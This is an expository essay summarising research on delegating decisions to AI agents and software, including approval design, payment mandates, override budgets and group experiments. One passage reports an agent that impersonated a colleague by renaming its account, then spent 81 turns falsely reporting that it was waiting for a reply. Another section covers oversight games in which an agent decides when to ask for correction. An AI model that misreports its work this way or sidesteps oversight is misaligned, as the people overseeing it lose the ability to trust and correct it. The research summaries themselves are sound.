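On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed their system, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

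The controller was working alone and didn't know what instructions the crews had received from their collision-avoidance systems. His instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the systems' instructions might have worked if both crews had followed them. The danger came from leaving each crew to choose between two sources of instructions. Because crews must act quickly and together, there is little alternative to the current international rule, which requires pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

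When fog or storms reduce the number of aircraft that can land at a US airport, the Federal Aviation Administration may start a ground delay programme, holding flights at their departure airports and assigning them later arrival slots. The agency allocates the slots mainly by the original schedule. Each airline can then choose which of its own flights use its slots, provided the flights can arrive in time.

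Suppose an airline receives landing slots at 9:00 and 9:40, with a half-empty flight scheduled first and a flight with sixty connecting passengers second. The airline can swap them because it knows about the connections, the crews' remaining hours and the aircraft due for maintenance. The swap takes no slot from another airline and doesn't change how many aircraft land. The central authority makes the decisions that have to be made for all the airlines together, and each airline keeps the choices that depend on its private knowledge.

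This arrangement also had to deal with strategic reporting. Under earlier procedures in the 1990s, an airline that reported a cancellation could lose the slot, so it had a reason not to report it, even though the slot then went unused. A later procedure, called compression, moves other flights into the gap and gives the airline a later slot that it can use, so the airline loses much less by reporting honestly.

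But the airline's discretion does not extend to its passengers. Those on the half-empty flight wait forty minutes longer, and nobody asks them.

### What people want to keep

A designer can also ask people which decisions they want to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly selected task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. They rated how much of the task an AI system should do if it could do all of it.

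People rated how much they wanted the AI to do on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, work 1.96, physical health 1.95 and creative work 1.93. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and 32 per cent of its ratings were "none". Across all areas, 16 per cent of ratings were "none" and 15 per cent were "the entire amount". People were also divided on personal finance, where 19 per cent chose "none" and 17 per cent "the entire amount", a split that the average doesn't show. A single default would suit many of these people badly.

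Wanting more automation was most strongly associated with trust in the AI. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it, which gives some support to treating participation as valuable in itself. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar conclusion from the employer's side, arguing that organisations should delegate choices that matter a lot to the worker but little to the organisation, such as clothing and hairstyle.

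Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while people keep the consequential decisions. Respondents' written answers support this only in part. About 66 per cent of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26 per cent asked for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept review, approval, override or the final decision for a person. Some respondents may have assumed that the AI would seek approval and so not mentioned it. One wanted a scheduling AI to ask "before confirming any appointment", but 77 per cent of the answers about appointment scheduling asked the AI to carry out the task.

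The survey asked for opinions about hypothetical agents, and 88 per cent of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. It asked each person about delegating a task, but did not ask the others whom the task might affect. Once other factors were taken into account, people who thought a task mattered more for the well-being of those they cared about did not want noticeably more or less automation. One parent's willingness to let an app divide the holidays is therefore poor evidence that the other parent would accept it.

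### Should the better decision-maker always decide?

The rule needs refining even when there is only one person and one agreed aim. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study machines that act without anyone reviewing their choices. The person and the machine see different features of a case. The person hands over the kinds of case in which she expects the machine to do better, and the designer has to decide how the machine should handle them.

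In their worked example, the person can distinguish four equally common kinds of case. She makes no error on one kind, but her average squared error on each of the other three is 272, so her overall average is 204. A machine built to do as well as possible on every case averages 202. Under the simple rule, the machine would therefore decide every case, because its average error is slightly lower.

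If the person keeps the kind of case she handles perfectly and hands over the rest, the team's average error falls to 54.5. If the designer instead builds a second machine only for the cases she will hand over, the team's error falls to about 5.3, although this machine would have an average error of about 268 if it handled every case alone. An agent for booking flights could similarly improve at personal trips if its designer stopped training it on business trips that users book themselves.

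The best machine for a team can thus perform worse on its own than other machines. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding it is computationally hard in general, so no known method does so efficiently in every case. Designers can instead observe when people use a machine, rebuild it for those cases and repeat. This often worked fairly well in simulations, but it can settle on a design that isn't the best available. Greenwood and colleagues also assume that people know whether they or the machine will do better in each kind of case, which would be hard for a new user to know.

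The rule works better when applied to each kind of case separately. It then fits Überlingen and the comparison of two medication lists, where everyone wants the same result. But it still requires a correct answer against which to measure both decision-makers, as every case in Greenwood and colleagues' model has. There may be no correct way for two parents to divide the holidays. Even an app that perfectly predicted how each parent would feel about every split would have to weigh one parent's disappointment against the other's. Groups have gained overall from delegating to software in some experiments, but a group's members can still disagree about who should receive the gain.

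Rosa's discharge involves both kinds of decision. Software may be better than anyone on the ward at spotting a dangerous difference between her medication lists, but a clinician can better judge whether she is well enough to leave. Whether she should wait until Friday depends partly on what she cares about. She can't have the final say while another patient needs the bed, but somebody with the authority to grant her request could read it before the software plans for Thursday.

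## Designing the points at which people decide

Reserving a decision for a person doesn't determine how she will make it. A hospital could reserve Rosa's discharge for a clinician but present it as item 58 in a list of sixty approvals. Someone also has to design the decision points, the moments when a person can approve, change, refuse or instruct. The table compares six devices for designing them.

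| Device | Mechanism | Cost in attention | Typical failure | Effect on waiting parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The software stops until a person says yes | Grows with the number of actions | People approve without reading | They wait for the approver, with no fixed limit |
| Standing instruction | A person sets limits in advance, and the software acts within them | Mostly at the start, then whenever circumstances change | A case arises that nobody foresaw, or the instruction goes out of date | No wait if the case fits |
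| Spending or risk threshold | The software asks only above a set amount or risk score | Depends on how many cases exceed the threshold | Small actions add up, or the software scores a risky case as safe | Only parties to large or risky cases wait |
| Veto window | The software announces an action and takes it unless someone objects in time | Somebody has to watch for announcements | An absent person's silence counts as consent | The wait has a fixed maximum, but nobody can rely on the result until the window closes |
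| Question from the agent | The agent asks for a fact or preference it lacks | One interruption per question | The agent doesn't recognise that it should ask | Everyone whose question is further back in the queue waits too |
| Escalation | The software hands the whole case to a person, often a senior one | High, because she has to work out what has happened so far | The case arrives late or without its context | Often the longest wait |

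Approving every action suits a process with a few large steps, but people who face a stream of requests tend to stop reading them. Suppose the supermarket's program makes 40 changes to the rota each week, and the manager needs two minutes to check each one, or 80 minutes in total. If the program asks her to check only the five changes that affect three or more people, she needs 10 minutes, but nobody reads the other 35, and 20 of those might be to Ben's shifts. A limit on the number of changes to any one person's week would catch this.

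Veto windows need similar care. If three departments each get a day to object, one after another, the plan is held up for three days. If they all get the same day, the plan can go ahead after one, although an objection from any of them may send it back to the others. The hours a window covers matter as well as its length. A window from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning lasts 62 hours but gives an office worker no working time.

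Any of these devices can also leave out the people affected by the result. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, people can suffer the consequences of a system without having delegated anything to it, so they need their own ways to be notified, challenge decisions and obtain a remedy. The manager's veto can help Ben only if he can reach her before the window closes.

### Signing an instruction and approving a purchase

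Payment systems must distinguish precisely between an instruction and an approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification from a project Google started, describes how a software agent can buy something for a person and prove to the seller that it has permission to do so.

AP2 has two modes. In direct mode, the buyer sees the finished checkout, which the merchant has signed, and explicitly approves both the purchase and the payment. In autonomous mode, she approves a set of constraints and can then leave. The agent later assembles a checkout that meets the constraints and signs it with its own key. The specification uses "open mandate" for the constraints and "closed mandate" for the authorisation of a particular purchase. AP2's home page describes a similar division between an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate".

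Suppose a buyer, Lena, wants a train to Lyon on Friday, after four o'clock and for less than €90. In direct mode, she sees the 17:12 at €84 and approves it. In autonomous mode, she signs her constraints in the morning, and the agent buys a seat on the 22:40 for €61. The purchase satisfies every constraint, so the merchant's check succeeds, even though Lena would have paid the extra €23 to avoid arriving after midnight. Her signature shows only that she authorised any train within those limits, not that she chose the 22:40.

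The specification includes several protections against an agent misusing an instruction. The screen where Lena signs must run on deterministic code, with no language model. Her open mandate must name the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, so it cannot use one instruction to approve several purchases. The merchant and the payment companies then check the finished purchase against her constraints, also in deterministic code.

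These checks can enforce only what Lena manages to express. Anyone who adds a new type of constraint to AP2 has to supply an algorithm for evaluating it, which is easy for "arrives before 21:00" and hard for "not too tiring". In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and every other participant saw, which in Lena's case was a price limit and a departure time.

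The two modes also affect other people differently. In direct mode, a colleague who plans to travel with Lena has to wait until Lena looks at her phone. Autonomous mode gives the colleague an answer sooner, but it may commit both of them to the 22:40. AP2 doesn't currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, such as Lena's agent instructing her colleague's.

### When should an agent ask?

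When an instruction omits something, the agent can search for the answer, ask, or get on with other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that work for the same person. In the paper's running example, a procurement manager has agents handling different purchases, and each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

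In each period, an agent can search old orders for the missing requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question. The manager is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. Each period of delay costs w, each search costs c, and each answer costs η. Interrupting the manager with a question has a separate cost.

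Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let q(k) be the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures. While the manager is away, an agent with a pending question and no other work should keep searching only if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an expected wait of 1/a periods. In one of their examples, there is a 60 per cent chance that the requirement is in the records, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is. The first search then succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but after five failures the next has only about a 2 per cent chance. With w and η at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the agent should stop searching after those five failures. It should make its first request for an answer at once if the fee for an interruption is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, and after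 three if it is 8.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask early when it has plenty of other work. An idle agent loses nothing by searching first, whereas a busy one would have to stop working to search but could keep working while it waits for a reply. In one case, adding a single unit of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. In their example of letting agents withdraw questions, this probability also rises from 50 to 75 per cent, while total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore end up with a worse system.

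The order in which the manager answers questions also matters. Suppose task A is urgent but has a 75 per cent chance of being resolved from the records, while the less urgent task B has a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only two tasks, she should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A may well be resolved from the records, leaving her free for the third task. A score calculated for each task separately cannot give the right order in both cases.

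Wang and colleagues estimate how much two tasks delay each other when they share a manager. Across 864 simulated portfolios of three or four tasks, their method cost on average 0.07 per cent more than the best possible policy and 18 per cent less than always asking the manager. It saved only 1.1 per cent compared with a policy that planned for each task separately, but 12.1 per cent with 48 tasks. They also tested the method with language-model agents on simulated procurement tasks, using a script that always gave the right answer as the manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the saving over separate planning averaged 11.2 per cent, though it varied greatly across the ten portfolios.

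All the tasks in this model serve one person, who can weigh them against each other. If the tasks belong to different parties, the delay weights determine who waits. When only the manager can resolve the remaining questions and the agents have no other work, the best policy in the model is to answer in descending order of weight. In a queue that keeps filling, a party with a low weight might never get an answer. Setting the weights is therefore an allocation decision and belongs in the inventory.

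### Agents that learn when to check in

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that learns from experience when to ask a person for oversight. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can correct the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

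Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone where it used to ask can't make the person worse off by doing so. They assume that each player's expected payoff splits into a shared part and a part that the player's own behaviour can't change. If the agent gains from its switch, the shared part must have risen, and the person receives the same rise. The other part of her payoff could still fall, so they also assume that it doesn't. This second assumption excludes people who benefit directly from being asked, such as a mother who wants the app to consult her about Christmas even if it would guess her answer correctly.

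The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. But two parents who disagree about Christmas have no single reward that represents them both. Overman and Bayati also give a bound for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private part of the reward is at most d per step, the person's loss is at most 4d/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and d at 0.1, the bound is 40, a weak guarantee when the penalty for one unsafe step is 50.

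The stakes are roughly the same in their simulated grid, where an agent has learned an efficient route before lava appears on it. The simulated overseer can recognise lava but doesn't know the way, so she replaces a dangerous move with a random safe one. About 15 per cent of runs broke the safety rule at first. After training, none did, and the players asked and oversaw at about 28 per cent of steps. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations in 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. Language models played both the agent and the human in these scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired person would respond.

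The person in this game can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the restriction in a version where each side has private information. When the agent acts alone, it doesn't observe whether the person was willing to oversee, so it can't learn from her choice what she wants. An agent that rarely asks therefore has few chances to learn that it should ask more often.

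Agents also fail to act on evidence of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, and because the sample included only failures, the figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

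For this reason, a designer shouldn't rely on the agent's own judgement for every request. Code that the agent can't bypass can enforce spending limits and block forbidden actions. A time limit on unanswered questions would have ended the wait for Alex Turner.

Escalation also works only if the person who receives the case can act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. Otherwise she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she is blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the system over time. A clinician who corrects the same medication error every morning needs a way to reach somebody who can change the software, as well as a way to correct that day's list.

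### Instructions that develop through use

People often can't write good instructions until they have seen what the software does with them. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool for organising seminars. The organiser starts with policies in ordinary language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails. The agent proposes a plan and shows the policy behind it, and the organiser approves or edits the plan and the emails. If a speaker makes a request that no policy covers, such as presenting by video, the agent stops and asks the organiser, then saves the answer as a rule for similar cases.

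Ten people aged 21 to 30, all daily users of generative AI, tried the tool in a laboratory on two consecutive days, arranging four dates with four simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and their comfort with letting it draft and send emails without confirmation rose from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send emails that clarified a misunderstanding barely changed. One participant wanted to check these emails because the policies usually didn't cover them.

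Two organisers also used the tool for three real events, inviting 27 speakers in all. They approved every action, so the deployments didn't test what happens when the agent sends emails without approval. One organiser went back to the simulation because real speakers behaved in ways that hadn't come up in the earlier rehearsals.

Rising comfort is only useful if people still catch the errors that matter, and Long and colleagues didn't measure whether they did in the laboratory study. One participant reported skimming the rest of the interface because the tool would flag anything unusual. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the detector behind these flags was right 93 per cent of the time. That is good for a prototype, but a person who has stopped reading everything else will miss whatever the detector misses.

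Saving answers as rules also risks applying an exception to everyone. An organiser who lets a distinguished professor speak by video may not want to offer this to all speakers, and the others won't know that her answer to the professor also decided their requests. The tool lets users inspect and edit the rules afterwards, but it could also ask "just this once, or always?" when the organiser answers, which would take one more click.

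### A limited number of overrides

Some organisations limit how often staff can override a default, either openly or because places are scarce and managers tolerate only so many overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides. In each period, two households compete for one place in a housing programme. The default gives the place to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can override it if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override, Δ, is the difference in benefit between the two households.

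Let V(τ, k) be the highest total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. The default yields μ per period on average, and with probability p it already matches her judgement. Then

V(τ, k) = μ + pV(τ−1, k) + (1−p)E[max{V(τ−1, k), Δ + V(τ−1, k−1)}]

The expression in braces is her choice. She can keep the override for later, or take the gain now and continue with one override fewer. She should use it when Δ is at least

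V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)

which is the value of carrying that override into the next period.

Suppose she has two periods and one override. In each period, she has a 50% chance of a gain, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If she still has the override in the last period, she will use it on any gain, so the override is then worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average. The threshold in the first period is therefore 3, so she should pass over a gain of 2 and take a gain of 10. This rule earns her an average of 4.75 above the default, compared with 4.5 if she takes the first gain that appears. If she had two overrides, the threshold would be zero and she would take any gain.

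Multiplying every gain by a thousand would also multiply the threshold by a thousand, so her choices would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove in general that the rate of overrides doesn't depend on the units or average size of the benefits. The shape of the distribution does matter, because rare, very large gains make it worth waiting, while gains of similar size favour using overrides early and routinely. If the gains were 2 or 4, for example, the threshold would be 1.5 and she would take the 2 at once.

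The model counts total welfare, so it does not show which households lose. Each override takes a place away from the needier household. The budget also makes a household's outcome depend on who came before it, because a household that arrives after the last override has been used gets the default, however strong its case.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers had no formula and used their own judgement, so the researchers reconstructed a baseline by fitting a small decision tree to 34 household features. They counted a placement as discretionary when it differed from the tree's prediction.

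Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with how many places had recently opened up. For each additional household that left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were about 5 per cent lower. The odds that they would choose transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter were about 2 per cent higher, though the evidence for this is weaker. The odds of a departure from this baseline were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

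The pattern resembles a caseworker using a budget of overrides early, but the authors caution that these results are descriptive. Households that wait through a weekend may be worse off by Monday, which would produce more departures even if caseworkers were not rationing them. The link with open places fits the authors' model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people use a resource more freely when there is more of it. The records contain neither the gains nor any fixed budget of overrides.

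Pokharel and colleagues suggest that software should help caseworkers judge when to use an override, as well as which cases deserve attention. If a company limits overrides, the manager at least needs to know how many remain and what kinds of cases usually come later. A limit is a poor choice for decisions like Rosa's discharge, because a clinician who has used up her overrides has formal authority over the next patient but no discretion.

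### Keeping people's judgement active

Designers can also arrange a decision point so that people think before they see the proposal. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a decision task with AI suggestions. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

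Later tests support the idea, with reservations. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants in simulated cases. Incorrect AI support made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging the case themselves. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional view first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

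Recording a view first protects people from bad proposals but also loses some good ones. It makes most sense where errors do serious harm or where the system needs the parties' own wishes as input. The parenting app could ask each parent to rank the holiday weeks before it proposes a split, and keep the rankings hidden until both are in. The supermarket manager can't draft four hundred shifts by hand every week, but she could draft one Saturday's shifts and compare them with the program's version.

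Designers can also ask people to give reasons for their decisions. Many forms require a reason only from someone who refuses a proposal, which makes agreeing quicker. Requiring a reason for agreement too removes that difference, though people may paste in the same sentence each time. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. On this evidence, the reason should go to somebody who will read it. Each week, the manager might explain to a colleague why she agreed to the proposals for five randomly chosen shifts, and the company could use seeded errors to find out whether this helps her notice bad proposals.

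## Experiments on groups whose members delegate to software

The tests of whether people think before they see a proposal gave each participant a separate task. When several people have to reach an arrangement, one person's use of software also changes the offers, risks and information that the others face. Only a few experiments have studied such groups with money at stake. In some, delegation seems to have raised the group's earnings, and in others it ended the small concessions people had been making to each other. One of the most disruptive systems could only swerve, so the software's capability explains little of this difference.

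### One agent, used in three ways

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of AI help, which they called an adviser, a coach and a delegate.

The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The experimenters gave each player private values for the colours, so a red chip might be worth more to one player than to another. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random for the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on the value they gained.

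Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, in varying order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three kinds of help. The adviser suggested a move that the player could revise, and the coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. On every turn, players could also ignore the AI and act for themselves, so delegating one offer didn't commit them to delegating the next. The other players couldn't see whether they had used the AI.

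Afterwards, 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach. The other 21 per cent wanted none of them. One participant who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The groups' results were the opposite. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible from trading. Groups without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier study. The table gives the estimated change from that figure, along with the buyer and seller's joint gain from each accepted trade.

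| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gain | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Offers made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, manual offers | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

If access to the delegate made no difference, a gap of 0.084 or more would still occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. After correcting for this, they get p = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and call the result suggestive. The effect on individual players was weaker still.

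The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. When agents played all three seats in simulations, they reached 0.595, or 0.058 more than people alone. Access to the delegate apparently added more than that, although people delegated only about half of their offers and a quarter of their responses. Perhaps people and agents trade better together than either does alone, but chance variation in the sample would also explain the result.

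### Did people filter out the AI's good ideas?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the absence of a "human filter", since its offers reached the other players unedited. People tend to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but forgo much of the possible gain. The AI proposed bigger trades. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. Only 30.5 per cent of the coach's users changed an offer after hearing its comments. When the coach commented on whether to accept another player's offer, they kept their original decision 96 per cent of the time.

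This account fits the figures only in part. Adviser and delegate games had about the same number of accepted AI-assisted offers (158 and 160), and those in adviser games were nearly as good. The games differed more in the offers that people made without the AI. These manual offers account for almost nine-tenths of the extra value that delegate games produced over adviser games (gains multiplied by number of trades). Players' edits to the adviser's suggestions can't explain much of that, and players bypassed the adviser slightly less often than they bypassed the delegate.

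Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved bargaining even for players who never used it to make an offer. Those players gained 0.218 on the individual version of the scale, compared with 0.201 for players who did use the delegate and 0.179 for players in the earlier groups without AI. If the delegate had exploited the unassisted players, they should have gained the least. However, the difference between 0.218 and 0.179 is not significant after correction, and in adviser games a similar number of good AI offers did not benefit players who didn't use the adviser.

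Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that selection could produce the same pattern. Strong bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the alternative was to delegate the whole move. If weaker bargainers delegated, their poor offers would no longer have counted among the manual ones, and the average manual offer would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

Slow responses also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. The model took about 10.6 seconds to answer, and players had 60 seconds to make a proposal. With the adviser or the coach, a player had to read the answer and decide in the time left, while the delegate acted without that step. Haste may explain some of the behavior that looks like a determination to stay in control. A fairer test would stop the clock while the model is working.

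The 72 unassisted groups took part in an earlier study, which weakens the comparison with them. The platform, pay and rules were the same, but the participants may have differed.

The assigned payoffs matter most for anyone designing a rota program. The experimenters set the value of each chip, so the agent had an exact and complete statement of its user's interests. Unlike a supermarket manager changing a rota, the chip traders knew nothing relevant that the software didn't, so their changes were unlikely to help. They also wouldn't trade with each other again after the session. Zhu and colleagues note that modest, even trades may build trust in a longer relationship, where the filter's benefits could outweigh its drawbacks.

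### Cars that swerve by themselves

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people online for *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Working in pairs, the participants drove small robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road in a laboratory, watching through cameras on the cars. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, but earned less the longer she took and nothing after 30 seconds. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of her speed.

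Game theorists call this situation the chicken game. Let b be the value of a clear run and c the cost of swerving.

| Your choice | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 (a crash), or b − c* with automatic steering | b |
| Swerve | b − c | b − c |

Without automatic steering, a driver does best to swerve if the other driver will go straight, and otherwise to go straight. Drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns swerving, which gives each an average of b − c/2 per round.

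Automatic steering swerves both cars at the last moment, so two drivers who go straight get b − c* instead of crashing, where c* is the time lost in the automatic swerve. If c* is no larger than c, going straight is at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does. If b is 10, c is 4 and c* is 3, for example, swerving earns 6 whatever the other driver does, while going straight earns 7 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves. Both drivers therefore go straight and get 7, although they would average 8 by taking turns to swerve. If c* were 1, they would get 9 by both going straight, which is more than they would get by taking turns. Taking turns earns more than both going straight only when c* is more than half of c.

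In the sessions without messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6 per cent of manual rounds. This rose to 48.6 per cent with automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came near an obstacle, and fell to 4.7 per cent with automatic steering. Braking gave the drivers time to work out who would yield. Drivers with automatic steering approached faster and usually let the car swerve for them. They had fewer collisions than manual drivers, but no pair took turns.

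Half of the pairs in the main experiment could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Messages raised the share of rounds in which drivers took turns from 5.3 to 24.7 per cent with manual driving and from 7.3 to 32.0 per cent with automatic braking. With automatic steering, the share stayed at zero. Drivers with automatic steering seldom sent messages, and the cars often passed each other before the recipient could see one.

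The change in payoffs can't be the whole explanation. Some cars had both systems, and in these an automatic swerve delayed the car more than a voluntary one, so the drivers again had a financial reason to take turns. Even with messages, they did so in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, against 32.0 per cent with braking alone. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped seeing the narrow road as a problem they shared.

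Automatic steering still raised earnings. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 for manual drivers. They even earned more than the pairs in other conditions who managed to take turns, probably because the automatic swerve cost so little that drivers had little money to gain from reciprocating. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7 per cent surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the experimenters assigned the cars, so this doesn't show that anyone would choose to pay it. Drivers did value concessions to some extent, since they were more satisfied with a counterpart who had given way to them, whatever they earned.

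Another 30 pairs had automatic steering for only half of the game. Drivers soon gave way less often when the experimenters switched it on after the fifth round, but did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds when it was switched off. If a company introduces such a system as a trial, withdrawing it may therefore not restore the old behaviour. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from 15 pairs of strangers who had automatic steering from their first meeting and so had no earlier habit of taking turns to return to.

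Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, then tested whether it mattered that the cars were real. They had 120 pairs drive either robot cars or similar cars in a virtual landscape. Among drivers who steered for themselves and could send messages, those with real cars took turns in 24.7 per cent of rounds and those with virtual cars in 17.3 per cent. Without messages, the rates were 4.7 per cent with real cars and 15.3 per cent with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting, and earnings again rose.

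The participants' comments differed too. One who had steered manually wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." Another, who had automatic steering, had tried to go as fast as possible and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver".

Coordination software could have a similar effect, though these experiments didn't test it. Suppose the supermarket's program finds cover within seconds whenever a cashier can't come in. Ana no longer has to ask Ben for a favour, so she doesn't owe him one. The shop may be better staffed most weeks. But when half the staff have flu and the program finds nobody, the manager would have to rely on employees' willingness to swap shifts, which those favours used to maintain.

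### People who spoil an agreement between machines

Cooperation between firms can hurt customers, as when two firms keep prices high by not undercutting each other. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play rival firms in pairs. Each firm set a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if its price was 4 or less. Two firms that both charged 4 earned 120 points each. A firm that dropped to 3 won all the customers and earned 180, until its rival responded. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance that the pair would play another, and everyone played five games.

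The researchers used an algorithm that had learned in simulation to keep prices high. It charges 4 as long as both firms do. If the rival undercuts it, it charges 1 and returns to 4 only after a round in which both firms have charged 1. Two copies hold the price at 4 indefinitely without an explicit agreement, the kind of outcome competition authorities worry pricing software will produce.

A third of the participants set every price by hand. Another third could hand all pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. The rest could have the algorithm recommend a price in each round and could override the recommendation. Both groups with access to the algorithm had seen how well it performed in the past and had practised against it.

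As in the chip game, people preferred help they could overrule. On average, 82 per cent adopted the algorithm when it only made recommendations, compared with 53 per cent when adopting it meant delegating fully.

In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to about 3.2, from 2.5 among people who set prices by hand. By the fifth game, people pricing by hand had learned to keep prices at about 3.1, while the average was only 2.7 where people could delegate and 2.2 where they could take recommendations. Had the experiment stopped after one game, delegation would have appeared to raise prices rather than lower them. The chip traders played only one game with each kind of help.

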